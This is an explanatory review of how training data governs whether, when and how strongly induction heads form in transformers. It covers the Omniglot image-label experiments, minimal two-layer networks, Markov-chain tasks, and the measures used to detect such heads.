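# How training data makes induction heads form, delays them or prevents them

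## What an induction head is and how its formation is measured

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains the pair "A B" and A appears again later, the head attends to the B that followed the first A and raises the predicted probability that B comes next. Induction heads form during training, and the training data determines whether and when they form and how strong they become. Researchers have studied this dependence since 2022 with handwritten characters, artificial sequences and edited web text. Some measured what a model predicts, and others measured where its individual heads attend. A model's predictions and its heads' attention often change together, but one can change without the other.

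A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability (in nats, if the logarithm is natural), so lower is better. Each position in the text has a vector of numbers, and a stack of layers adds to these vectors in turn. Most layers contain several attention heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which gave the first description of induction heads, describes the basic action of any attention head as moving information. The head reads from the vectors at some positions and writes to the vector at another. Its attention is the set of weights, adding up to one, that determine how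 much it takes from each position. Where a head attends and what it copies from there depend on separate matrices, so researchers can measure the two separately.

### The two-step circuit

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the circuit on the sequence "a b c a b" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The task is to predict what follows the second b, which is c if the pattern holds.

In the first step, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and writes the previous token's identity into the current position's vector.

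| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | nothing (no earlier token) |
| 2 | b | "a came before" |
| 3 | c | "b came before" |
| 4 | a | "c came before" |
| 5 | b | "a came before" |

In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the b at position 5, with the information added at the earlier positions. Position 3 matches because its vector now holds "b came before" alongside the token c. The head attends to position 3, not to the earlier b, and copies c. This raises c's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

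A single attention layer cannot normally do this. A head computes its attention between two positions from the vectors at those positions, and without the first step nothing at position 3 indicates that a b came before the c. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position (the part of the vector's content that the head matches against) with the key at the previous position, in a proportion that training could adjust. This supplies the missing information without the first step. One-layer models, which otherwise never show the sudden improvement that accompanies induction heads, then showed it, and deeper models showed it earlier than usual.

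Real induction heads carry out the two-step operation but also do some fuzzier matching. In a comment published with the same paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing the heads' attention in two-layer models with idealised patterns. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference that removing the head causes. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and a rule that also matched on two preceding tokens added another 10%. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs that in GPT-2 an earlier head instead finds the previous copy of the current token and passes its position to the induction head, which shifts it forward by one. Partly for these reasons, they define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time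 (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

### Abrupt formation early in training

Anthropic's 2022 paper followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, in a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. In the same window, the loss curve had a small bump and the models became much better at using earlier text. This ability, measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there.

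For example, in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model predicts the final piece of "Dursleys" far better after the window than before it, because the name has already occurred. It gets worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

This result shaped later research, but it provides limited evidence about the effect of training data. All the models were trained on the same tokens in the same order, except for a few small ones trained on another dataset, which showed the same abrupt change. The authors had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each larger model, and they warned that some other mechanism might form at the same moment. Later studies have reported that induction heads form at widely different token counts, and researchers still dispute whether these heads underlie all in-context learning.

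### One answer, two ways to reach it

In-context learning means predicting from information in the current input, without changing the weights. In-weights learning means predicting from associations that training has stored in the weights. The two often give the same answer. Suppose a news article mentions "Barack Obama" and the word "Barack" later appears again. A model can predict "Obama" because the pair is common in its training data or because the pair appeared earlier in the article. We can't tell from the correct prediction alone which route the model used, and either route lowers the loss during training.

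Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, deliberately used training data that lets a model predict labels either from memory or from the context. Each sequence consists of images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a query image whose label the model must predict. A character keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can memorise it. In many sequences the query character also appears earlier with its label, so the model can look it up. Two tests measure these abilities separately. The first uses characters the model has never seen and assigns their labels afresh in each sequence, so the model can only find the right label in the context. The second uses familiar characters that do not appear in the context, so the model has to rely on what its weights store.

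In tests on text, random tokens serve the same purpose as the unseen characters. The model's weights hold no reliable association between two randomly drawn tokens, so a model that completes the pair on its second appearance must have used the first appearance.

### Measuring heads and measuring models

The standard measure of a head is its prefix-matching score. Take a sequence of n random tokens, show it twice in a row, and average the attention that the head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed its first occurrence:

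score = (1/n) × Σ α(i, i − n + 1), summed over positions i = n + 1 to 2n

α(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. With n = 3, the input is "a b c a b c", and the relevant weights are α(4, 2), α(5, 3) and α(6, 4). If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.21 on this tiny example because it has so few positions to attend to. With 50 tokens shown twice, the usual choice, it would score only about 0.014. Chance therefore matters a good deal for models with very short contexts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, simulated random attention and found that a score must reach 0.72 in a context of four tokens, and 0.16 in a context of sixteen, to be above chance at the 1% level.

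The test sequences also differ between studies. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) used 50 tokens repeated four times and found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.3 or higher, with some reaching 0.98. Because scores form a continuum, the number of induction heads counted in a model depends on the cut-off chosen.

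An induction head is defined by its output as well as its attention, and logit attribution measures the output. It converts a head's output directly into contributions to the logits and calculates the share of the positive contribution that goes to the correct next token. It misses any effect the head has through later layers. Olsson and colleagues used a related copying score, which measures whether a head raises the logit of the token it attends to. One head in their 40-layer model, active in translating between English, French and German, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but 0.20 on copying, perhaps because later layers have to process its output first. Many other heads copy without matching any prefix, so a high copying score alone does not identify an induction head.

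Recall accuracy is a measure of the whole model: the share of positions in the second copy where its top prediction is the correct token. In a 125-million-parameter model, Aoyama and colleagues saw recall accuracy jump at about the same time as the measures of individual heads, though slightly later. This kind of delay is built into the measure, because accuracy doesn't change when the correct token rises from last place among 50,257 tokens to second. The mean rank of the correct token does improve in that case.

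Few-shot accuracy is a less direct measure of induction heads. The model receives several worked examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, then a new input, and has to give the matching output. Many people call this in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) gives good reason not to treat high accuracy as a sign of induction heads. In its tests, the correct output does not appear anywhere in the prompt, so the model cannot simply copy it. The paper compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task itself, in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Some heads score fairly high as both types, so Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models above one billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as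 little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads reduced it sharply. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

A change in the training data could therefore raise few-shot accuracy without affecting induction heads, or affect induction heads without raising few-shot accuracy. Showing that a model depends on its induction heads requires disabling them and measuring the effect. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) does this by silencing the top 2% of heads in each layer, ranked by a copy score, and comparing the drop in performance with the drop from silencing the same number of random heads.

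Plotting a head's score over training shows whether the head formed, how strong it became and when it emerged. A head has formed if its score rises clearly above chance, and its strength is the level the score reaches. For timing, Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments to the curve (flat, steep, flat again) and take the first joint as the emergence point. Other studies have used the steepest slope or the first crossing of a threshold, so emergence times from different papers are not strictly comparable. Training steps and token counts are not interchangeable either, because a model with larger batches reads more tokens per step.

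### When copying pays

Three properties of training data come up throughout this research. One is burstiness, the tendency of an item to occur several times in one context and be absent from most others. For example, "Dursley" appears many times on the first page of *Harry Potter* but rarely in other texts.

In a Zipfian distribution, an item's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^s, where the most common item has rank 1. When the exponent s is 1, roughly its value for many natural languages, the tenth most common item occurs a tenth as often as the most common. When s is 0, all items are equally frequent. In English, "the" appears on nearly every line, while a very large number of words are rare, such as "Grunnings", the firm Mr Dursley directs. Chan and colleagues point out that rare items are often bursty, meaning that they are disproportionately likely to recur within a single context.

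Bigram repetition is the recurrence of the same pair of adjacent tokens within one context, as when "Mrs" is again followed by "Dursley". It is a stricter condition than burstiness. If a page mentions "tea" five times with a different word after it each time, the earlier mentions don't help an induction head predict the next word. Aoyama and colleagues measure two parts of this property. Repetition frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, and repetition reliability is the probability that such a token has the same successor as before. In the sequence "a b c d e f a b e f", the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so frequency is 0.4. The repeated a is again followed by b and the repeated e by f, but the repeated b is followed by e instead of c, and nothing follows the last f. Reliability is therefore 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

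A little arithmetic shows when training rewards copying. Let q be the repetition reliability of a pair and p the probability that the weights alone already give to the second token. A model that adjusts its prediction from p to q, and rescales the other tokens to fit, lowers its expected loss at each repeat by

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For a pair like "Mrs Dursley", suppose the weights alone give the second token a probability p of 0.001, and its true probability q after one mention of the pair is 0.5. The gain is then about 2.8 nats. For "Barack Obama", if p is 0.9 and q is 0.95, the gain is less than 0.02 nats. There is no gain when p equals q, however often the pair recurs, or when tokens never recur within a context. Copying regardless of reliability can even make predictions worse, as the first "Mrs Potter" showed. An experimenter who wants to remove the reward for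 induction heads can therefore either remove the repetitions or make every pair so common and so fixed across the whole corpus that the weights predict it just as well.

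## Experiments with image and label sequences

Copying lowers the loss only when items recur within a context and the model cannot already predict what follows them from its weights. Chan and colleagues varied both conditions in artificial data, which let them change one property at a time. Other researchers were still reusing or simplifying this design in 2026.

### The Omniglot design

The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, with 20 handwritten examples of each. Each training sequence contains eight images, each followed by an integer label, and then the query. Only the prediction for the query counts towards the loss. The model was a 12-layer transformer with about 830,000 parameters, which is tiny compared with language models.

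In a bursty sequence, three of the eight context images show the query's character. Another three show a second character, so that the model can't succeed by choosing the most frequent label in the sequence. In a non-bursty sequence, all the images are drawn at random. With 1,600 characters, the query's character appears in the context less than 1% of the time, so the model has to rely on labels it learned earlier in training.

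To test in-context learning, the context includes four examples of each of two characters that were not in the training data, with one character randomly labelled 0 and the other 1. Only the model's scores for these two labels count, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. To test in-weights learning, the query is a character from the training data that does not appear in the context, and random guessing would be right about 1 time in 1,600.

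In training, the labels 0 and 1 had each belonged to another character, and the model had to override that association in the in-context test. The test therefore measures whether the model tends to rely on the context rather than on what it learned in training, as well as whether it can use the context. Chan and colleagues describe their results as a "bias" towards one kind of learning or the other.

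### Properties that favoured the context

As the share of bursty sequences rose, models did better on the in-context test and worse on the in-weights test. Some models relied on the context early in training and gradually came to rely more on memory.

Bursty sequences produced in-context learning only when the training data also contained many characters. Chan and colleagues kept 90% of sequences bursty and raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600. In-context accuracy rose and in-weights accuracy fell. Each character appeared less often in the larger set, but that doesn't fully explain the slower memorising, because the 1,600-character model still lagged far behind after the same number of exposures per character. Rotating and mirroring the images raised the number of classes to 12,800 and increased in-context learning further. However, some characters look the same when rotated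 or mirrored, so this last step could also give near-identical images different labels, which itself affects learning.

They tested that effect separately by giving every character several possible labels. The label varied at random between sequences but stayed the same within a sequence, much as "bank" tends to keep one meaning within an article. If a character has m equally likely labels, a model that relies on memory has an average loss of at least ln m, which is 2.3 nats for ten labels. A single earlier example of the character in the context removes that loss. More labels per character produced more in-context learning.

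More variation within each class led to more in-context learning, which surprised the researchers. They started with the easiest condition, a single unchanging image per class, then added random pixel noise, and finally used all 20 handwritten examples. Variation made it harder to match the query to the context, but it hampered memorising even more. The gain was limited because the full set of examples made recognition harder for both in-context learning and memorising.

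Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, attribute several of these results to models being more likely to learn from the context when memorising is difficult. On Omniglot, their models learned little or nothing from the context when trained on up to 600 characters. They did much better with 1,000, though some runs still failed. Starting from an image encoder that had already learned to recognise pictures made memorising easy, and in-context learning did not appear.

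In 20% of sequences, they also replaced the query's label with another character's, both in the context and as the correct answer. In-context learning then appeared with as few as 200 characters. This result supports their explanation less clearly than the others do, because the right answer in those sequences can only be found in the context, so training also rewards copying directly.

### What a skewed distribution contributes

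Every character was equally common in the experiments by Chan and colleagues described so far. They next drew characters from Zipfian distributions, keeping 12,800 classes and 90% bursty sequences. The second column of the table follows from the definition of the distribution, and the other two give Chan and colleagues' results.

| Zipf exponent | Draws that fall on the ten commonest classes | In-context learning | In-weights learning of those ten |
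|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 0.08% | high | none |
| 1 | 29% | high | high |
| 3 | 99.6% | lost | present, but weakened by the extreme skew |

Relative to a uniform distribution, Zipfian skew lowered in-context learning, and enough of it removed the ability. Summaries of this work often say nearly the opposite, that Zipfian data produces in-context learning. At an exponent of 3, a model that has memorised ten labels can answer nearly every query, so copying gains it almost nothing. Skew did add in-weights learning. With an exponent near 1, the model could learn the common classes in its weights, while the many rare ones still made context useful. Accuracy on the rare classes stayed at chance on the in-weights test at every exponent.

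The confusion probably arises because Chan and colleagues attribute in-context learning to "large numbers of rarely occurring classes", and in natural language rare words come with a skewed distribution. Rarity and skew can be separated in their experiments, since with 12,800 equally common classes every class is rare and there is no skew.

A later comparison by Bratulić and colleagues seems to support the common summary, but it can't show what skew itself does. They found more in-context learning with skewed training sets than with balanced sets containing the same number of images. The skewed sets also contained more characters, which favours in-context learning even without skew. The smallest balanced set had 200 characters and its skewed counterpart had 463; the largest balanced set had 600 and its counterpart had 1,551.

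### An induction head in a minimal network

Chan and colleagues recorded their models' predictions but did not examine attention heads. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, looked for the mechanism in a much smaller network, with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a classifier.

Random vectors replaced the images. Each class k has a fixed centre μₖ, and an item from that class is

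x = (μₖ + ε·η) / √(1 + ε²)

where η is fresh random noise and ε sets the within-class variation. This turns the properties of the Omniglot data into adjustable numbers: ε, the number of classes K, the number B of context items that share the query's class, and the Zipf exponent. There were 32 labels, and eight item-label pairs in each sequence.

Raising K, B or ε increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. With an exponent of 1, the network learned in both ways, though it memorised only the more common classes. The pattern therefore does not depend on handwritten images or a deep network. One difference was that Reddy's network always ended up memorising if any of the sequences were non-bursty, whereas the models of Chan and colleagues still learned from the context when 10% were. Copying a label from the context cannot work when the query's class is missing from it, so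 only memorising can answer every query in such a mixture.

Reddy tracked the development of in-context learning by adding sequences of entirely new classes with random labels, which the model could not classify from memory. Accuracy on new classes rose slowly and then jumped. Before the jump, the first head spread its attention evenly. Afterwards, each token attended to the previous one, and the query attended to the correct label. This is the two-step circuit of a previous-token head and an induction head, with each item stored at the position of its label.

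Attention maps show only that the head appeared when accuracy jumped. Reddy's stronger evidence comes from a model whose attention has only two adjustable numbers. One sets how strongly each token attends to the token before it, and the other sets how strongly the query attends to a label whose stored item matches it. With the same classifier on top, this model reproduced the effects of K, B, ε and the Zipf exponent. The attention maps come from training that included the extra new-class sequences, so this reproduction is the main evidence that an induction head forms on data with fixed labels alone.

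The slow climb before the jump turned out to matter too. During it, the network learned to pick any label present in the context, which raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. In a simplified formula for the loss, the classifier's sensitivity to labels starts at zero, where the slope of the loss with respect to it is

−(L − N) / (L(2N + 1))

with L labels in total and N in the context. For L = 32 and N = 8 this is about −0.04, a weak but steady push. As the classifier improves, the two attention steps begin to pay and grow quickly. If every label appears in every context, L equals N and the push vanishes. In that case only two of six runs of the minimal model learned to copy properly, and the full network also became unreliable. Data can thus reward copying fully and still fail to produce an induction head, for lack of an easier first step.

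Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, measured induction heads directly, using Omniglot images. They reassigned the labels in every sequence, so memorising a character's label did not help. The context held two characters, and they measured a head's strength as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. All the heads in the second layer of their network became induction heads to some degree as the loss suddenly fell.

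In this setting, induction heads formed later when the data had more characters or more labels. The researchers traced the two delays to different parts of the circuit by fixing some of its computations at their ideal values throughout training and letting the rest develop. The network took longer to learn to match the query to the right item when there were more characters, and to copy the label to the output when there were more labels.

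Chan and colleagues had found that more characters led to more in-context learning. Their labels were fixed, so extra characters made memorising harder and favoured using the context, which can make induction heads more likely to form. When labels are reassigned, the model has no fixed labels to memorise, so extra characters only make the circuit harder to learn and can delay induction heads.

### Can one model learn both?

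Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave similar tasks to 530 people and to small transformers modelled on Reddy's. The people saw a ring of seven pictures and seven digits with a query picture in the middle. The same picture also appeared in the ring, and the correct digit was always three steps clockwise from it, but nobody told them this rule. In the first experiment they had 150 practice trials with feedback, and could either work out the rule or memorise the digit that went with each picture.

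People who never saw the same query twice during practice scored 86% on new pictures, and were at chance on familiar ones when the ring didn't help. Those who practised with a Zipf exponent of 4, where one picture made up 139 of the 150 queries, scored 17% on new pictures and 97% on familiar ones. Transformers showed much the same pattern, and the switch occurred at an exponent of about 1 in both groups.

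Plotting each transformer separately, instead of averaging them, showed that 27% had learned only from the context and 67% only in their weights, across all the exponents. The remaining 7%, all trained at an exponent of 1, scored above chance on both tests but did poorly, and their use of the context amounted to picking one of its labels at random. Deeper networks, of up to ten layers, also learned one strategy or the other. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield conclude that the "sweet spot" at exponent 1 is a property of the population of models, and that no single model trained on a Zipfian distribution learned both strategies properly.

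This corrects the earlier result only in part, because the tests differ. Chan and colleagues considered only the model's scores for the two labels in the context. When they let the model choose among all its labels, models trained at exponent 1 often named a label that wasn't in the context, so they did noticeably worse, though still well above chance. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, repeated the Omniglot experiment and also obtained a model with both abilities at exponent 1, but judged that neither was at its best. In that design, the two abilities seem to coexist, but only partially and in a way that is easily disrupted.

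In-context learning also depends on the network's architecture. Chen and colleagues found that widening the image encoder from 64 to 512 dimensions nearly eliminated in-context learning, and that a 12-layer transformer learned more from the context than a 4-layer one. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), networks that run the same layers repeatedly, or that gain layers during training, appeared to favour the context more than ordinary networks of the same effective depth. Recurrent networks, an older type without attention, never did better than chance on Chan and colleagues' in-context test.

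A mixed distribution worked better than a Zipfian one. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield drew half the queries uniformly and half from a distribution with an exponent of 2. Of 50 transformers, 31 then did well on both tests, as did 17 of 50 people. Reddy had already found both abilities in one small network trained on a mixture of sequences, some of which required memory and others the context. Small transformers can evidently learn both strategies, but they need training data in which neither can replace the other.

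The order of the training data also mattered. People who saw the varied half first did better on new pictures than people who saw the repetitive half first, and no worse on familiar ones. Transformers trained in two blocks lost whatever they had learned in the first block, but ordering can help transformers in other settings. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. All 100 runs generalised when one task dominated at first, compared with 22 of 100 when the tasks were evenly mixed throughout.

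Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also examined attention. In a transformer trained on uniform data, the first head linked each label to the picture three places before it, and the second head linked the query to the correct label. The first head acted as a previous-token head at the distance the task required. In transformers trained on Zipfian data, attention resembled the ideal pattern for one strategy or the other, in line with their behaviour.

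### Exact copies and natural data

Omniglot characters are simple black-and-white drawings. When Bratulić and colleagues applied the same recipe, with 90% bursty sequences, to photographs from CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101 and to images of textures, no in-context learning appeared. They then replaced the three context images of the query's class with three copies of the query image, and in-context learning became strong on all three datasets. On Omniglot, a single exact copy in the context was enough.

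Their explanation is that the two halves of the circuit depend on each other. A previous-token head is useless until the model can match the query to the right image, and matching is useless until the label's position holds information about that image. An exact copy makes matching nearly trivial, so the previous-token head can develop first. In a smaller network, with three layers of one head each, label tokens came to attend to the preceding image only when the training data included exact copies, which is consistent with this explanation. Without such copies, this network showed neither a previous-token head nor any in-context learning, even on Omniglot.

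The benefit of exact copies is compatible with the finding that within-class variation favours use of the context. Bratulić and colleagues repeated an image within a sequence but kept the class's full variety across the training set, so the image was easy to match and the class was still hard to memorise. A class with only one image is easy to memorise as well as easy to match.

Ordinary text has this combination, because a repeated word is normally an exact copy, entering the model as the same token or the same few tokens in a row, and the number of words and contexts to memorise is enormous. Chen and colleagues made the image-and-label task closer to language by using the vectors that represent tokens in three Llama models, grouped into classes. A repeated class could then appear as a related token instead of the same one. With 90% bursty sequences and an exponent of 1, a standard transformer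 scored between 49% and 50% on the in-context test, where chance is 50%, and at least 96% on the in-weights test. Language-like statistics were therefore not enough to produce in-context learning in this experiment. The lack of exact copies is a plausible reason, but the experiment did not test it.

The benefit was smaller for recordings of brain activity, which are far noisier than photographs. Bratulić and colleagues had models classify imagined movements in three datasets held out of training. With burstiness alone, accuracy was 33% to 34%, about the 33% expected by chance. Exact copies and swapped labels together raised it to 38%, 40% and 48%. They call this reliable in-context learning, but the gain over chance was small on two of the three datasets.

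### Differences from running text

The Omniglot design rewards copying far more consistently than ordinary text does. Its loss covers one prediction per sequence, and when 90% of sequences are bursty, copying gives the right answer at least nine times out of ten. A language model's loss covers every token, and earlier text determines only some of them. The values at which behaviour changed, such as 1,000 characters or an exponent of 1, are specific to these experiments, and Chan and colleagues warned that the best exponent may differ under other training conditions.

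Labelled pairs also simplify the problem. Every image comes directly before its answer, and labels form a separate set of tokens that the network can learn to recognise early. Reddy's slow first phase, in which the network picks any label from the context, relies on that separation. Text has no such division, since the network may have to match almost any word at one point and copy it at another.

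Most direct measurements of induction heads in these experiments come from networks with two or three layers. Chan and colleagues used 12-layer models with 96 heads but reported only the models' predictions, so their results show when such models use the context and provide only indirect evidence about induction heads. The studies that measured attention used sequences of labelled items, so their values are not comparable with prefix-matching scores from language models.

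Aoyama and colleagues point out that burstiness, as Chan and colleagues defined it, is an all-or-nothing property of a whole sequence, and that even Reddy's graded version belongs to a classification task. They also distinguish repetition frequency from repetition reliability. Both earlier studies vary how often items recur but not how reliable the repetition is. A class that recurs within a training sequence always has the same label, so copying its earlier label is always correct.

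## Experiments with Markov chains and recall tasks

Several groups generate sequences of symbols from rules they choose. These sequences are closer to running text than labelled images are, and the researchers still control the data. Because they know the rule, they can calculate the best possible prediction at every position and what a cruder method would predict, then check which method a trained model's predictions resemble. This comparison isn't possible with web text, because nobody knows its true probabilities.

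A Markov chain is one of the simplest such rules. The probability of the next symbol depends only on the current symbol, and a table, the transition matrix, lists these probabilities. A chain with three symbols might have this one:

| Current symbol | Next is a | Next is b | Next is c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

From a, this chain usually moves to b, and from b it usually moves to a or c. It might produce "a b a b c a b a". If all the training data came from this one chain, a model could store the nine probabilities in its weights, and an induction head would not improve its predictions.

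### From counting symbols to counting pairs

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) drew a new random transition matrix for every training sequence, so the model couldn't rely on probabilities stored in its weights and had to estimate them from the sequence so far. Most of the experiments used two or three symbols, sequences of 100 tokens and a transformer with two attention layers. Copying the symbol that followed an earlier occurrence is much less reliable here than with labelled images, because with three symbols, two occurrences of the same symbol are followed by the same next symbol only half the time on average.

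The models went through three stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. Then they predicted each symbol according to how often it had occurred in the sequence, and finally according to how often it had followed the current symbol. After "a b a b c a b a", where the current symbol is a, the three methods give different answers:

| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal guesses | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
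| Symbol counts | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Pair counts | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| True probabilities | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

For symbol counts, the table uses plain frequencies: a makes up four of the eight symbols, b three and c one. (The exact best prediction from symbol counts has no simple formula.) For pair counts, the best estimate of the probability that j follows i is

(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

where c_ij is the number of times j has followed i so far, N_i is the number of times any symbol has followed i, and k is the number of symbols. In the example, a symbol has followed a three times, and each time it was b, so b gets (3 + 1) / (3 + 3), or 0.67. The added 1 and k leave some probability for pairs that have not yet occurred.

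The loss fell quickly to the level a model can reach by counting symbols, stayed near it for a long time, and then dropped again to nearly the best possible value. By the end, the two layers had formed an induction circuit whose second layer attended to every earlier match, which in the example means all three b's. Copying from all these positions at once reproduces the pair frequencies, and Edelman and colleagues call such a head a statistical induction head. One-layer models never made the second drop. When the next symbol depended on the two symbols before it, models with three heads per layer went through a further stage, in which they moved from using pair frequencies to using triple frequencies. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) extends the statistical view by describing the matching in an induction head as a smoothed estimate over partial matches, not only copying from repeated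 contexts.

The long middle stage could help the induction head form or delay it. To find out which, Edelman and colleagues trained models on several families of two-symbol chains. In one family, both symbols are equally common in every chain, so symbol counts don't help predict the next symbol. For example, a chain might stay on its current symbol 90% of the time, whichever symbol that is. In a family at the other extreme, the next symbol hardly depends on the current one, so symbol counts are almost the best guide. Models trained on chains with uninformative symbol counts learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original mix of chains.

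This suggests that symbol counting delays the induction head, but making symbol counts useless also increases the advantage of pair counts over the next-best method, and that larger advantage could speed up learning by itself. A mathematical analysis of a simplified two-layer model separately supports the idea that symbol counting is a distraction. On the original mix, the first training step pushes the first layer towards attending to the current token, which suits symbol counting. The push towards the previous token becomes dominant only at the second step, once the second layer has started to match symbols. When symbol counts are uninformative, the strong early push towards the current token disappears.

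### Few chains or many

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that using a new chain for every sequence amounts to unlimited data. A model then has nothing to memorise except the general method. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) instead fixed a set of chains before training and drew every sequence from one of them. The set contained between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten symbols, and the sequences were 512 tokens long. The number of chains measures task diversity, meaning how many different rules generate the training data.

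With a fixed set of chains, a model can use the sequence to recognise which chain it comes from and recall that chain's probabilities from its weights. Suppose the training data contained only two chains, equally often, the one tabulated above and another in which b follows a with probability 0.2. In "a b a b c a b a", b follows a three times. Those three steps alone are 0.8³/0.2³, or 64, times as likely under the first chain. On that evidence, a model that recognises chains would give b a probability of about 0.79, much closer to the true 0.8 than the 0.67 from pair counting. On a sequence from a third chain, it would still predict a blend of the two chains' probabilities.

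Park and colleagues distinguish four methods, because a model can use symbol counts or pair counts, either to recall a training chain or to estimate the probabilities directly. They tested whether a model relied on pairs by shuffling the sequence, which preserves the symbol counts but destroys the pairs. They tested for recall by giving the model sequences from new chains and checking whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of random chains.

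With few chains, a two-layer transformer predicted the training chains well and new chains badly. At about 64 chains, the error on new chains fell abruptly, and beyond that number it was almost as low as on the training chains. These results are a snapshot at step 839, and the length of training matters too. With 128 chains, an induction head emerged after about 600 steps and improved predictions on both old and new chains. The error on new chains then began to rise again. With 64 chains, the model slowly went back from estimating to recalling after about 1,000 steps. Recall gives a lower loss on the training chains, so further training favours it. (Other researchers have since worked out the mathematics of such competition between circuits.)

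This extends the finding by Chan and colleagues that more characters led to more in-context learning. In both cases, having more to memorise favours using the context. But the number needed depends on the model and the data. When Park and colleagues made the model's vectors four times as wide, direct estimation from pairs appeared only at 1,024 chains instead of 64, which they attribute to the larger model's capacity to memorise. With two symbols instead of ten, it almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. A two-symbol chain has only two free probabilities, against 90 for ten symbols, so each chain is much easier to store. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses the same task and also measures data diversity by the number of chains.

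Recall in this task differs from the in-weights learning of the Omniglot experiments because the model still has to read the context to recognise the chain. It may even need similar attention heads to collect pairs, so an attention pattern like an induction head's would not prove that a model estimates the probabilities from the context alone. Most of the evidence for the four methods comes from the models' predictions, but Park and colleagues also found some internal evidence. They could reconstruct the training chains' matrices from neurons outside the attention layers when the model was recalling chains by their pairs, but not when it was estimating.

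### Pairs that hold only within one sequence

Some pairs are common in all text, while others matter only in one document. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, put both kinds into every training sequence. They generated strings of 256 characters from the character-pair frequencies in a sample of Shakespeare, except that a few trigger characters were each always followed by the same partner within a sequence. The partners changed from one sequence to the next. In one sequence, b might follow every a and s might follow every t. A model can store the ordinary pairs in its weights, but it has to find a trigger's partner in the context.

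Two-layer transformers learned this task by forming an induction head. From a trigger's second appearance onwards, they predicted its partner with over 99% accuracy when every sequence used the same triggers, and with 95% accuracy when the triggers also changed between sequences. One-layer models reached about 55%. The researchers followed training in detail in a simplified two-layer model, which learned the ordinary pairs before it formed the induction head.

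The simplified model learned to use the context more slowly when sequences had fewer triggers, when the triggers were always the same rare characters, and when the triggers varied between sequences. Bietti and colleagues suggest that few or rare triggers mean fewer partners to predict, so the part of the head that turns a copied character into a prediction gets less training. They suggest that varying triggers slow learning because the head has to learn to match many more characters.

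Faster learning had a drawback. With fixed triggers, the induction head was active only for those characters. It would probably score poorly on the usual prefix-matching test, because most of that test's random tokens would not be triggers. With varying triggers, the head responded to any repeated character, including those whose successor was not fixed, and the model often predicted the copied character even when the ordinary pairs made it unlikely. Models trained with partners drawn evenly from all characters did well on both common and unusual partners, while those trained with partners that followed the Shakespeare frequencies did worse on unusual ones.

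Bietti and colleagues also studied the order in which the parts of the circuit develop by freezing some of them for the first 300 training steps. The matching steps learned nothing until the output step had begun to work. The output step could learn without them because whenever a trigger reappears, its partner is already somewhere in the context, so even a head that attends evenly to everything picks up a faint signal of the right answer. The second layer's matching seemed to develop next, and the previous-token head last.

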